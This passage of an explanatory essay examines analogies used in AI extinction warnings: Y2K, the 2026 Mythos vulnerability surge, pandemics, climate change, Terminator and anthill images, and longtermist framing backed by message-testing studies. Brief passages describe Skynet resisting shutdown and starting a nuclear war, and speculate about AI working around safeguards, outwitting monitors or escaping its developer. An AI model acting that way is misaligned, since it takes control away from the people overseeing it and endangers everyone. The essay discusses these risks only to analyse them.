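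Italy had also done more about Y2K than it appeared to. *Y2K aftermath* (The CFO, 2000) reports that large companies there and in Spain treated Y2K as a global problem and worked on it whatever their governments were doing. Thomas quotes estimates of spending in 1999 of $195 per telephone line in the United States and $97 in Italy, using lines as a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had. By that measure Italy spent much less, but it did not ignore the problem. Some failures abroad may also have gone unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the chairman of the Senate committee as saying that many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their failures. The committee's list for Italy includes court computers failing in Naples and Venice and a court system in Bari erasing its 1999 data, though the committee could not verify the reports it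 collected. These failures would still fall short of the collapse that the travel warnings implied.

Quiggin replied to the argument about latecomers that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices that each needed checking, Italy could not have gained much from checks in America. He added that if waiting worked, Australia could have waited too. His second point is fair for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to go first. The countries that started early were generally those that depended most on computers.

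His first point does expose a real exaggeration. The most frightening predictions, of blackouts and failing aircraft, depended on "embedded" chips inside ordinary equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of these to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times less. The Cooperation Center concedes that when such equipment did "fail", managers often lost some information but the service wasn't interrupted.

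Whether the year 2000 repairs were needed depends on the system. The early failures and the clock tests show that billing, payroll and banking software would have gone wrong on a large scale without them. *Y2K*, which Quiggin wrote 25 years after the event, accepts that critical systems needed repair and that for programmers in large organisations the work was a success. One of his readers, who had worked on laboratory software in the late 1990s, recalled finding faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland. But there is little evidence that whole countries would have lost power, and Quiggin is probably right that many smaller organisations wasted their money. How much they wasted is unknown, because hardly anyone seriously studied the costs and benefits afterwards.

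Nearly everyone who has given a verdict on the year 2000 bug had a stake in it. Koskinen and Thomas had led parts of the repair effort, and the Senate committee had spent two years urging people to prepare. Quiggin had predicted in print in 1999 that little would happen.

### The preparedness paradox

Y2K is a standard example of the preparedness paradox, the tendency to judge a danger exaggerated because preparation prevented the damage. The public saw the warnings and then an uneventful New Year's Day, but very few people saw programmers correcting dates in old payroll systems. Loeb expected these workers would never get the credit they deserved, because they had worked behind the scenes (Silva (2020), in *How the End of the World Came and Went*). Silva also quotes Anthony Fauci, then a leading American health official, who said early in the coronavirus pandemic that he liked people to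 think he was overreacting, because it meant he was doing the job properly.

But people would also have thought so if he had been overreacting, because the absence of problems doesn't show whether the repairs were needed. Quiggin noticed that this protected anyone who recommended a complete programme of repairs, since they could always credit the programme when nothing went wrong. A manager who advised waiting would save the organisation some money if things went well and take the blame if they didn't. Under those incentives people will over-prepare for some dangers and afterwards sincerely believe that they prevented a disaster.

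Deciding which lesson is right requires evidence of what would have happened without the preparation, and for Y2K some of that evidence exists. An engineer could move a clock forward, see the system fail, repair it and run the test again. Chrysler can therefore say with some confidence that it avoided a locked factory. Nobody has comparable evidence that the repairs prevented a national blackout, so "it didn't happen because we acted" is a much weaker defence of that prediction. The Cooperation Center wrote in its own report that the full extent of the threat "will never be known" because people dealt with the most critical parts of it.

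Someone defending a warning about AI can use Y2K to argue that a quiet outcome doesn't prove a warning false, but this gives no reason to think that any particular warning is true.

### What people concerned about AI have made of it

It is unclear who first compared AI risk with Y2K. One detailed version is the LessWrong post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, which takes most of its evidence from Thomas's lecture. Its author works on programming tools and had a mentor who built such tools in the Y2K era. The post gives humanity "a solid F" for its response to the coronavirus in March 2020, but presents Y2K as a case in which countries faced a technical danger together and succeeded. The author hopes that preventing misaligned AI will go more like Y2K.

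The post offered hope to people who already worried about AI. It wasn't designed to convince doubters, and it would need some changes before it could. For example, it repeats the claim about 15 reactor shutdowns, which a well-informed sceptic could use to discredit the rest. Readers also wondered why Y2K had gone so much better than the pandemic. One pointed out that companies had about three years to budget for the repairs. Another thought the decisive advantage was that people could change a computer's date and see what would happen if nobody acted, which has no easy equivalent for AI.

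The newspaper columnist Peggy Noonan took the comparison to a much wider audience in 2023 with *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*. The column starts from an acquaintance's theory that the century so far has been "a reverse Y2K". According to the theory, people feared that computers would cause havoc at midnight, which didn't happen. Computers then caused havoc gradually, through things like addictive and divisive algorithms, and few people took precautions because 2000 had turned out all right. Noonan thinks people are accepting AI just as passively, and asks them to concentrate on it "as if this is Y2K, only real".

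Noonan doesn't quite settle on a view of Y2K in the column. She allows that the remedies "may have saved the day", which is close to Thomas's view, but the phrase "only real" works because readers believe the original danger was imaginary. The phrase helps a campaigner because it starts from what many people already think and doesn't require an explanation of how the computers were repaired. But it also reminds readers of a time when the experts seemed to be wrong, and the campaigner must then ask them to believe that this time is different.

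A sceptic can dismiss a warning about AI just by mentioning Y2K. Thomas complains that people cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings, such as those about climate change. The podcast You're Wrong About describes a typical argument in which one person calls Y2K a hoax and another replies that people came together and fixed it. It describes both positions as rather detached from what really happened. The same exchange could take place in a debate about AI.

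A more careful sceptic could draw a better argument from Quiggin's paper, although it isn't about AI. Quiggin observes that few policymakers took the writers who predicted the end of civilisation seriously, but that they still affected the debate. Officials who wanted to check every system could present themselves as the sensible centre and dismiss "fix on failure" as the opposite extreme. An opponent of strict AI rules might say that predictions of extinction similarly make very expensive precautions look moderate. That would be a reason to examine the cost of each proposal, but it wouldn't settle whether the predictions are true.

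In his May 2026 essay, Loeb agrees with people promoting the extinction warning that Y2K was a serious danger averted by hard work, not a hoax, but he writes that it can't reveal whether AI will end the world. He thinks doomsday stories distracted people from what Y2K had shown them, which was how far electricity, banking and telephones had come to depend on computers that most people never saw. Official standards from around 1970 had allowed two-digit years for efficiency, and a choice that looked harmless became very expensive 30 years later. Loeb wants people to ask which of today's technical standards for AI might cause similar trouble, and what happens to those who refuse to use AI once their bank and phone company rely on it. He suspects that talk of extinction draws attention away from these dangers, which he thinks Y2K should have taught people to notice.

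## How well the comparison fits AI, and the comparisons that compete with it

With both Y2K and advanced AI, technical people warned of a danger in software before most of the harm had happened. Speakers who draw the comparison usually also want to suggest that people can deal with AI as they dealt with the bug. Whether they can depends on how far AI shares the features that made Y2K manageable.

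| Feature of Y2K | Does the risk from advanced AI share it? | What an honest speaker can say |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | No. Nobody knows when, or whether, dangerous systems will arrive. | Preparation takes years, so it has to start without a date. |
| A known fault | Partly. Researchers have recorded misaligned behaviour, but the catastrophic version is a forecast. | Describe the recorded cases and admit which part is a forecast. |
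| A known repair | No. Some safeguards exist, but nobody has a method sure to work on superintelligence. | The work includes research that could fail. |
| A cheap test of doing nothing | Mostly not. Developers can test today's models but not future ones. | Nobody has the kind of proof that Chrysler got from its clocks. |
| A problem that does not adapt | No. A capable system might work around its safeguards. | A repair that works now might stop working. |
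| Owners who bear the cost of failure | Partly. A catastrophe would hurt the developers, but also everyone else. | Outsiders have a reason to demand a say. |
| A clear end | No. Each more capable model raises the question again. | The work needs permanent institutions. |

Y2K's fixed date greatly helped managers organise repairs, because they could count back from 1 January 2000 to see when testing had to begin. AI risk, by contrast, is "perpetually 'five years away'", as Bryan (2026) complains in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*. A campaigner could solve this by naming a year, but if that year passed quietly, doubters would take it as a refutation even if the danger was only late.

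The comparison is weakest on the repair. Fixing Y2K was tedious, but programmers knew how to find the date fields, expand them and test the result. That is why President Bill Clinton could predict in July 1998, in a speech that Loeb quotes, that with proper action Y2K would be "the first challenge of the twenty-first century successfully met". Nobody can responsibly promise that about AI. *How hard a problem is alignment? My opinionated answer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, guesses that researchers have done 10–20% of the necessary work. It puts the total effort above that of developing steam engines but probably below the Apollo programme, and doubts that researchers will finish in time at the present rate.

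Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, is more hopeful about the technical side. He used to think that preventing misalignment would take a brilliant new insight. He now says, in a remark quoted in Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, that people know of about 40 measures that don't seem that hard and would probably remove much of the problem. If he is right, AI is more like Y2K than it first appears, because the main difficulty is getting organisations to do work they already understand. But Dahlgren also reports that Shlegeris thinks an AI takeover is 40% likely, so he can't be very confident that organisations will do that work.

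They may be reluctant because the repair would mean giving up something they want. Bryan points out that nobody wanted two-digit years to break banking software, whereas millions of people are trying to make AI more powerful and more autonomous. Banks could expand a date field without taking anything away from their customers, but limiting what an AI system can do on its own may remove what its customers pay for.

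Organisations missed Y2K faults even with all the advantages in the table. In the last days of December 1999, card terminals made by Racal began rejecting valid cards in thousands of British shops, because they checked dates four working days ahead and couldn't recognise the year 2000. Retailers put their losses at $5 million, according to a news report quoted in the LessWrong post *Y2K*. Campaigners can fairly use this as a modest argument for caution about AI, where engineers know much less about what to look for.

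The Y2K bug also did not resist repair. The LessWrong post contrasts it with the coronavirus, since no new variant of the bug appeared to undo the consultants' work after a bank sent them home. Bryan draws a similar contrast with AI, noting that no date field ever wrote a persuasive memo telling people to stop worrying, and that nobody became emotionally attached to one. None of the agents in METR's catalogue defeated a monitor, so an AI that reliably outwits its overseers is still a prediction. But the extinction warning depends on that prediction, and a speaker who relies on the Y2K comparison leaves it out.

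The incentives also differ. Chrysler would have paid for its own locked factory, and a bank that repaired its software early lost no customers to rivals that waited, but an AI company that slows down might well lose customers to its rivals. Its owners would also suffer if AI caused a catastrophe, but they would share that loss with everyone on Earth while keeping the profits from going ahead. Some suppliers did exploit Y2K by refusing to certify equipment that had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy replacements. That business ended soon after the new year, but Bryan thinks AI companies can go on selling both superintelligence and the fear of it indefinitely.

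One reader of the LessWrong post grouped Y2K with acid rain and the ozone layer, as problems that companies could solve with a single investment at some point over several years. Many companies used Y2K workarounds that only postponed the problem by 20 years, but most could still finish the job. An AI developer that makes one model safe has to do it again for the next, which may have capabilities the last one lacked.

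Y2K still appeals to speakers because it is easy to explain. As Bryan says, a senator could understand that "the computer thinks it's 1900". But understanding two-digit years doesn't teach a listener anything about misalignment, which the speaker has to explain separately. The comparison supports only the narrow claim that institutions in many countries can act on a technical warning before most of the damage happens, not that they will do so again for a problem that lacks most of the features in the table.

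### Who had to believe the warning

The people who needed to hear the alarm about Y2K were mostly specialists and managers, although campaigners sometimes treat it as a triumph of raising the alarm. Companies came under pressure from auditors, Visa and each other. In June 1998 the building company Bovis wrote to warn the owners of 870 buildings that heating, ventilation and intruder alarms might fail. Deloitte hired an aircraft hangar and filled local hotels with consultants just to do the work for General Motors in Europe. Thomas thinks failures did not spread between companies because the major supply chains included the largest firms, which had checked their own systems and the connections between them.

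Bovis was writing to people who owned a possibly faulty system and could pay someone to check it. Members of the public had much less to do, although owners of Windows 95 computers needed an update. In Italy, where few people knew what the bug was, large companies made repairs and little went wrong. Italy is only one country, and it benefited from work done elsewhere, but its experience suggests companies could act without widespread public awareness.

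Public alarm may have helped in less visible ways, such as by pushing politicians to hold hearings or making managers afraid of looking negligent. Nobody has separated its effect from the auditors' effect, so Y2K is weak evidence that mass persuasion works. It is better evidence for writing to insurers, auditors and large corporate customers, who could refuse to deal with a developer that can't show its systems are safe.

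One difference from Y2K may make a good case for mass persuasion about AI. Companies wanted their payrolls to work in January 2000, so they needed little forcing to fix the problem once they understood it. But limits on AI development would go against the wishes of some of the richest companies in the world. Governments might therefore have to impose them, and elected governments usually want to know that voters agree.

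### The second Y2K of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found a bug that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, the search also found several dozen other issues and used about $20,000 of computing power over two days. The security researcher Niels Provos checked and found that he had made the mistake himself as a doctoral student. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while an earlier Anthropic model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

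Security people made the Y2K comparison almost immediately. In *Anthropic's Mythos is Here*, Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked whether this was really a Y2K-level moment and answered "Yes!" He thought countries had handled Y2K because they treated it as a problem for the whole system, with a hard deadline and national resources, and he wanted them to do the same again. Two days later, the technology writer Anil Dash made the comparison at greater length in *Y2K 2.0* (2026). Dash wrote that organisations everywhere would have to update their systems at once, but this time they did not know which systems were faulty, and "we don't know what date the new millennium starts".

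Despite these two gaps, the comparison fits well. The flaws are mistakes that nobody wants, often in code that nobody has looked at for years. Programmers know how to fix a flaw once they find it, and the system's owner usually has a strong interest in installing the fix. Owners can also use an AI model to search their own software for flaws an attacker would find, which is about the closest anyone has come to the Y2K test of setting a system's clock forward.

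The response also looked like the response to Y2K. iTnews' *AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic's Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* reports that officials in the United States, Canada and Britain met leading bankers about the model. Many businesses began work immediately, although Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, found very uneven progress by October. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install fixes, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*.

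By mid-November, companies and researchers had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (2026) cites a security firm that knew of 1,363 that attackers had used, or about 1.4%. Quiggin would probably take this as a reason to focus on critical systems, as he recommended for Y2K. Hurried repairs can also do damage, as happened at the Pentagon on New Year's Eve in 1999. Several large organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, suffered outages that November. Experts in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) suspected rushed updates, which often go into core systems without full testing. However, the US director of national intelligence saw no sign that the outages were related.

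Mogull saw a more basic weakness in the comparison. Correcting the code doesn't correct the problem, because tens of thousands of organisations install updates too slowly or don't know what software they run, and many home routers will never be updated. Attackers also look for whatever the defenders miss, whereas nobody was hunting for unrepaired date fields in 1999.

In December the Y2K label spread to encryption. Global Finance magazine ran the headline *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K* (Daly, 2026). On 2 December OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Apple and others urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The US National Security Agency said that discoveries by AI companies posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. But according to another government statement the same day,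 there was no immediate and widespread threat (The Korea Times, *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears*, 2026).

Here too, engineers already have a replacement to install, and organisations have set their own deadlines because there is no fixed date. Britain's cybersecurity agency advises them to complete early migration by January 2031, while the internet company Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, also expects the wider surge in software flaws to end. In an interview reported by Nolan (2026) in *'This isn't over'*, he predicted "two years of pretty scary disclosures", after which software would be safer than before.

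Loss of control has no such ending in sight. If every bank and hospital installed every correction by 2028, criminals would have fewer ways in and an AI system that escaped from its developer would find it harder to spread, so the work would help a little with both dangers. Mythos failed to break into the Linux operating system remotely after several thousand scans, because older layers of protection held. But a company could still train a system whose goals it had not managed to set, and then give that system passwords and a job, so that it would not need to break in.

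The revival therefore makes Y2K less useful for the extinction warning in one respect, because anyone who hears about "AI's Y2K" in late 2026 will probably think of software updates. It also showed again how easily the comparison can weaken a warning. The Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, in its coverage of the call for new encryption, recalled the turn of 2000 as a time when people expected a catastrophe that never came.

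Hendrix and Faler counted 25 names for the flood of flaws, among them "Vulnpocalypse", "Patchmageddon" and "vulnerability tsunami". Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a US government cybersecurity official, objected that people find it harder to act on a serious threat if it has an unserious name and sounds unsolvable. Y2K at least sounds solvable, because people solved it, but whether it sounds serious depends on what the listener remembers.

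### Pandemics, nuclear war and the climate

The best-known rival comparison is with pandemics and nuclear war. A one-sentence statement of May 2023 urged the world to make preventing extinction from AI a priority alongside them. In a preamble more than twice as long as the statement (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023), the Center for AI Safety, which organised it, explained that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help.

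The signatories ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, without claiming that it works like a virus or a bomb. People who disagreed about how AI might cause a disaster could therefore easily sign the sentence. The comparison also gives the public a sense of scale and implies that governments should be in charge, while the Y2K comparison does neither well. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that it was not too early to prepare for AI, because the public had not been thinking about pandemics before the coronavirus. He also thought AI needed the kind of international cooperation that countries had used to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

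The sentence doesn't explain why AI might kill anyone, and listeners who assume AI is dangerous in the same way as nuclear weapons will get some important things wrong. Governments own all nuclear warheads, a warhead stays where it is until a person decides to launch it, and office workers don't depend on warheads to do their jobs. A pandemic is closer in some ways, because it spreads by itself and becomes harder to stop the longer people wait. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has compared AI to an engineered virus for this reason. But a virus has no plans, and it brings no benefits that would make people want to keep it. TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement* reports another objection, from people who thought society should deal with bias in existing AI systems instead.

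Climate change is a better guide to the politics of AI risk. Dahlgren notes that the climate and AI debates both concern points of no return, both have "doomers", and both involve a public that has already heard the warnings. In both, companies may put their commercial interests ahead of everyone else's. Dahlgren suspects that the main obstacle is a lack of political will, not a shortage of technical solutions, and Shlegeris's list of 40 measures would imply the same.

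However, the climate comparison makes the evidence for AI catastrophe look firmer than it is. Scientists have measured warming for decades and can explain its causes, whereas Dahlgren concedes that people understand the effects of advanced AI less well. The comparison may also suggest the wrong pace, since warming builds up over decades, while many who warn of extinction fear that AI could improve very quickly. Climate change is also a rather discouraging example of what happens after the public accepts a warning, since the world is not on track to meet its climate goals.

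### Robots and ants

Some advocates embrace the comparison with *The Terminator*, which others have spent years trying to avoid. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias argues that the useful part of the films happens off screen. The United States trusts a military AI called Skynet to run its defences, and it learns so fast that its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet cannot achieve its goals if it is off, so it starts a nuclear war. The story includes misalignment, resistance to shutdown and people discovering the mistake too late, none of which Y2K had.

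Yglesias also likes the third Terminator film, in which destroying one company's research only delays Skynet because rival armies have good reason to continue. This fairly illustrates why a single developer can't solve the problem by stopping. But he admits that most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun, and that a speaker must explain at once that androids are not the concern.

Opponents can use the same image. Butterick, in *Domination*, quotes a US congressman who argued for light regulation by saying that AI's possible harms did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". Butterick calls this the "Skynet fallacy", because an AI that wanted to defeat humanity would have cheaper methods than building metal soldiers. A politician who denies the least plausible danger can seem to have dealt with all of them. A commenter in the forum discussion *followup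 on terminator* warned that people may assume the speaker got the worry from the film. The commenter also expected the comparison to attract some audiences and put off others, so Englander's good experience with it may not carry over to everyone.

The image of people building over an anthill corrects the idea, familiar from films, that a machine would need malice to harm people. A construction crew is so much more capable than ants that it builds its road without considering them. Listeners can understand this in a few seconds. The image also distinguishes misalignment from the danger of bad people using powerful tools, since newcomers often confuse the two.

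But the ant comparison assumes what the speaker most needs to show, that people will fail to control AI. People can design, train and test an AI before deploying it, which ants can't do with a road crew, and the comparison gives no reason to expect those efforts to fail. It can also lead to fatalism, because an ant can do nothing about a road. A reader of Yglesias's article used a version of the argument, saying that people wipe out other animals without hating them, because the animals get in the way. The reader concluded that machines would replace humanity just as inevitably and that it made no sense to worry. This reader fully accepted the danger but saw no reason to act on it. Someone who hears the Y2K comparison may underestimate the danger, but will at least hear that people fixed a problem.

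### Comparisons as evidence

These comparisons can explain an idea, but none shows that the idea is true. *Against most AI risk analogies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that speakers choose them for the picture they create and that audiences then mistake the picture for an argument. Its example is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison of training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that might tear its owner's face off as an adult. The post asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a well-raised creature could turn out dangerous, but it does not show that AI probably will, because the retriever is an equally good comparison and suggests the opposite.

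Speakers choose between Y2K and the coronavirus in much the same way, since Y2K suggests that people will cope and the coronavirus suggests that they won't. The post recommends arguing from specific facts about AI instead. A commenter replied that this is hard because nobody has a detailed theory of future systems. The commenter added that someone who claims to be "extrapolating current trends" is also relying on a comparison, but less openly. Both the post and the commenter seem right. A speaker can avoid most of these problems by using a comparison to explain one feature of the risk, saying where the comparison stops fitting, and giving separate reasons for thinking the danger is real.

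Which comparison persuades people is a separate question. No one appears to have published a message test of the Y2K comparison, so campaigners and critics judge its effect from their own reactions or from guesses about what people remember of Y2K.

Such a test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give one group a plain warning, a second group the same warning with a brief mention of Y2K, and a third the warning with two sentences about the Y2K repairs. If the brief mention lowered concern and the longer version raised it, campaigners would know that the comparison works only when they have time to explain it. The researchers would need to report results by age, because nobody under 26 was alive on 1 January 2000. Younger readers may not remember Y2K as a false alarm, but they may also not understand the reference.

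## Leaving out the far future

Someone warning that AI could kill everyone has no obvious need to mention people living thousands of years from now. Many early advocates mentioned them anyway, because they saw the loss of all those people as the main reason extinction would be so bad. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, list the main defences of longtermism since 2003, by Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, William MacAskill and others, and note that all the recent ones appeal in some way to the "astronomical scale" of the future.

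By a rough calculation, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves, on average, 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today. But if humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 10 billion births in each century, 100 trillion people are still to come, and the same policy saves 100 million of them on average. Anyone who counts future people this way will think even a tiny reduction in risk matters more than almost anything a government could do for people alive today.

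Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would have enormous value. *Why I am not a longtermist* (2022) objects that nobody can reason about probabilities that small, since estimates about events decades away are accurate to within a factor of ten at best. But the essay also says its criticisms don't apply to AI risks that are likely within the next decade, so a person can reject longtermism completely and still worry about AI.

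### "You and everyone you know"

The blogger Scott Alexander thought advocates should take advantage of this. He wrote *Long-termism vs. existential risk* (Alexander, 2022) a few months before MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out, when effective altruists were increasingly labelling their work longtermism. A report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra had given a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On those figures, Alexander wrote, misaligned AI might kill anyone now under about 50, along with everyone they know. He expected this to worry people far more than a request to care equally about their descendants in the year 30,000.

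Alexander's advice was only about talking to people who aren't philosophers, and he didn't want philosophers to hide their reasons. Listeners don't have to accept a disputed moral theory to care that they might die. If they object, they will probably ask whether the danger is that high, which is the question a speaker most needs to discuss.

He also thought leaving out the far future would rarely change what anyone should do. To find an exception, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores future generations, while a longtermist would prefer the chance to prevent the war. But this choice never comes up, because nobody can end a billion people's poverty for certain.

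Alexander's readers found realistic cases where leaving out the far future matters. If only the living count, a disaster that kills everyone is hardly worse than one that kills 99% of people, so shelters where a few survivors could rebuild look like poor value. That matters more for pandemics than for AI. A more awkward case for AI is choosing whether to build a powerful system now, with some chance that it kills everyone, or wait a century until the chance is much smaller. People who care only about themselves may prefer to go ahead, since they would be dead before the safer version arrived. MacAskill similarly worried that people who heard only about the present generation might notice how much AI could do for them if it went well, decide that the risk was worth taking and campaign for faster development.

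Alexander also hoped that talking about existential risk would protect advocates from the charge that they neglect people who are suffering now. But Karpf still makes that charge in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, calling the focus on existential risks a cover for ignoring inequality, racism and sexism.

Seth Herd, in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, thinks even a few decades may be too far away, because people usually barely care about possibilities twenty years out. Herd has noticed that people who begin by saying AI wouldn't kill anyone often turn out to mean that they don't expect human-level AI in their lifetimes. Arguing with them about the danger is then pointless, so Herd would first discuss when such AI might arrive. Herd suggests saying that many experts expect it soon and others expect it later, so it might very well be soon.

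Herd considers this obvious from conversations and from watching politics, and offers no measurements. As a general claim it is too strong, because people save for pensions and take out 25-year mortgages. One of Herd's readers suggested instead that people ignore what might happen in twenty years because they can't see how their choices would affect it. Herd agreed that people care more when their decisions clearly matter. If that is right, the speaker must give people something useful to do as well as talk about a nearer date.

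### A price on the danger to people now alive

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that governments should spend much more on guarding against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter at all. They base this on the method governments already use to decide how much to spend on protecting the living. Both are sympathetic to longtermism but think it asks too much as a guide to public policy. A government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for things like underground colonies, where residents would train to rebuild civilisation. Most voters would reject such a government.

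The method starts from what people will pay for a little more safety. Suppose 10,000 people each face a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so economists put the value of a statistical life for this group at $10 million.

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, and a policy lowers its probability by one in a thousand. The policy prevents 330,000 deaths on average, which is worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million per life saved. If it lowers the probability by one in a million, it prevents 330 deaths on average and is worth $3.3 billion.

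If the calculation leaves out future people, the result depends almost entirely on the probability. A benefit of $3.3 trillion would justify very expensive restrictions on AI, while $3.3 billion would justify some research but not a policy that cost the economy $100 billion. A longtermist who overestimated the reduction in risk a thousandfold would still have 100 million future lives to count in the policy's favor. The same error could lead someone who counts only the living to support a policy that costs more than it's worth.

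One reply to Alexander's advice objected mainly that "you and everyone you know will die" is urgent only if the probability is around 1% or in the tens of per cent, and that the arguments for such figures are brittle. The writer's own estimate came mostly from a feeling built up over years of work on the subject, which nobody can pass on in a few paragraphs. *A case against strong longtermism* reports a related reply from the forecaster Eli Lifland, who argued that reducing existential risk loses much of its advantage over other ways of doing good if one ignores future generations.

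Shulman and Thornley take their probabilities mainly from Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% in a decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they assume a population of less than 9 billion. So an American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

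They then propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgment, lower the probability of a catastrophe by at least one in a thousand. Since they count only five in nine Americans as dying in a catastrophe, the measures save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Officials discount later benefits, and at 7% a year for ten years the total falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, including a reduction in risk five times as large, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

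The argument's weak point is the assumed reduction in risk of one in a thousand. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world, all consistent with what people know today, and to consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems plausible for vaccines and better laboratory safety. It is harder to judge for AI, whose risk estimates they call the most speculative of the three.

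AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $319.6 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. On their most cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000, so the case for research is strong even for someone who thinks the danger is small. A campaigner who wants to halt AI development can't simply rely on this result, because a halt might deprive people of cures and other benefits. Shulman and Thornley also count very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens that a strongly longtermist government would impose.

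The argument that spending on reducing AI risk would give people alive today good value for their money will probably be more persuasive to a finance ministry than to a public meeting. But a speaker accused of sacrificing the living for imaginary people can use it in reply.

### What people say about future generations

MacAskill wasn't convinced that mentioning the far future puts the public off. In his reply to Alexander, he cited message testing by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which the educated public responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. He now promotes the claim that protecting future generations should be *a* key moral priority, rather than the stronger claim that it should be *the* key priority.

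He listed the three messages that did best. One said the coronavirus pandemic showed the need to prepare for threats to humanity's long-term future. Another warned that your children or grandchildren had an uncomfortably high chance of facing such a threat. The third called for a good future for "the children of their children". None of the three mentioned AI. When people said how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last, though MacAskill thought this ranking didn't show very much.

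He gave no sample sizes or scores, and a reader who looked for the results on Rethink's website couldn't find them. The same reader thought the first two messages had done well because they were about risk. The objection is fair, but both messages also mention the future, so the list can't show which part people liked.

In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published a separate set of three pilot studies, *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* (EA is effective altruism). Longtermism did badly in both of the studies that included it. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated how much they liked each of a list of ideas on a seven-point scale. Roughly a third saw only the names, a third only descriptions and a third both. Longtermism did poorly in all three groups, and people most often picked it as the item they liked least. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was one of the better-liked names.

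In the other study, about 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions together. AI safety scored 6.00 on average, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. These differences imply that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, but only about 51% would rate it above global catastrophic risk reduction. Longtermism also came last when people chose the topic they would most like to learn more about.

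These results don't really contradict MacAskill's. The description of longtermism was about influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", whereas the messages he cited were mostly about children and grandchildren. People may well want to protect their grandchildren and still dislike a philosophy about the distant future. A speaker who follows Alexander's advice can therefore leave out longtermism and still talk about protecting grandchildren.

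The studies provide less evidence about the extinction warning itself. A person can like the idea of AI safety because it sounds harmless, without believing that AI could kill everyone. The remaining study came closer to testing the warning. It gave about 1,400 American adults either a moderate or a more controversial description of each of several causes. For AI, the moderate description was about making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, and the other mentioned human extinction. People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but the size of the difference varied greatly between causes. For pandemics, mentioning the destruction of humanity made no apparent difference. Rethink Priorities warned against relying heavily on these results until larger studies had repeated them, partly because people who rate several ideas side by side may be comparing them with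 each other.

It also found that informed guesses are a poor substitute for testing. Before announcing the results, it let people bet on six of them in online prediction markets, and the markets got four wrong. For example, the markets predicted that the British public would prefer effective giving to AI safety.

One of Alexander's readers, a psychology professor, gave another reason to keep mentioning the far future. People who already accept the danger can burn out or become fatalistic, and a picture of a good future reminds them what they are trying to protect. The professor suspected that many members of the public would also respond better to hope than to alarm, but said someone should test this.

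### When the danger is only a few years away

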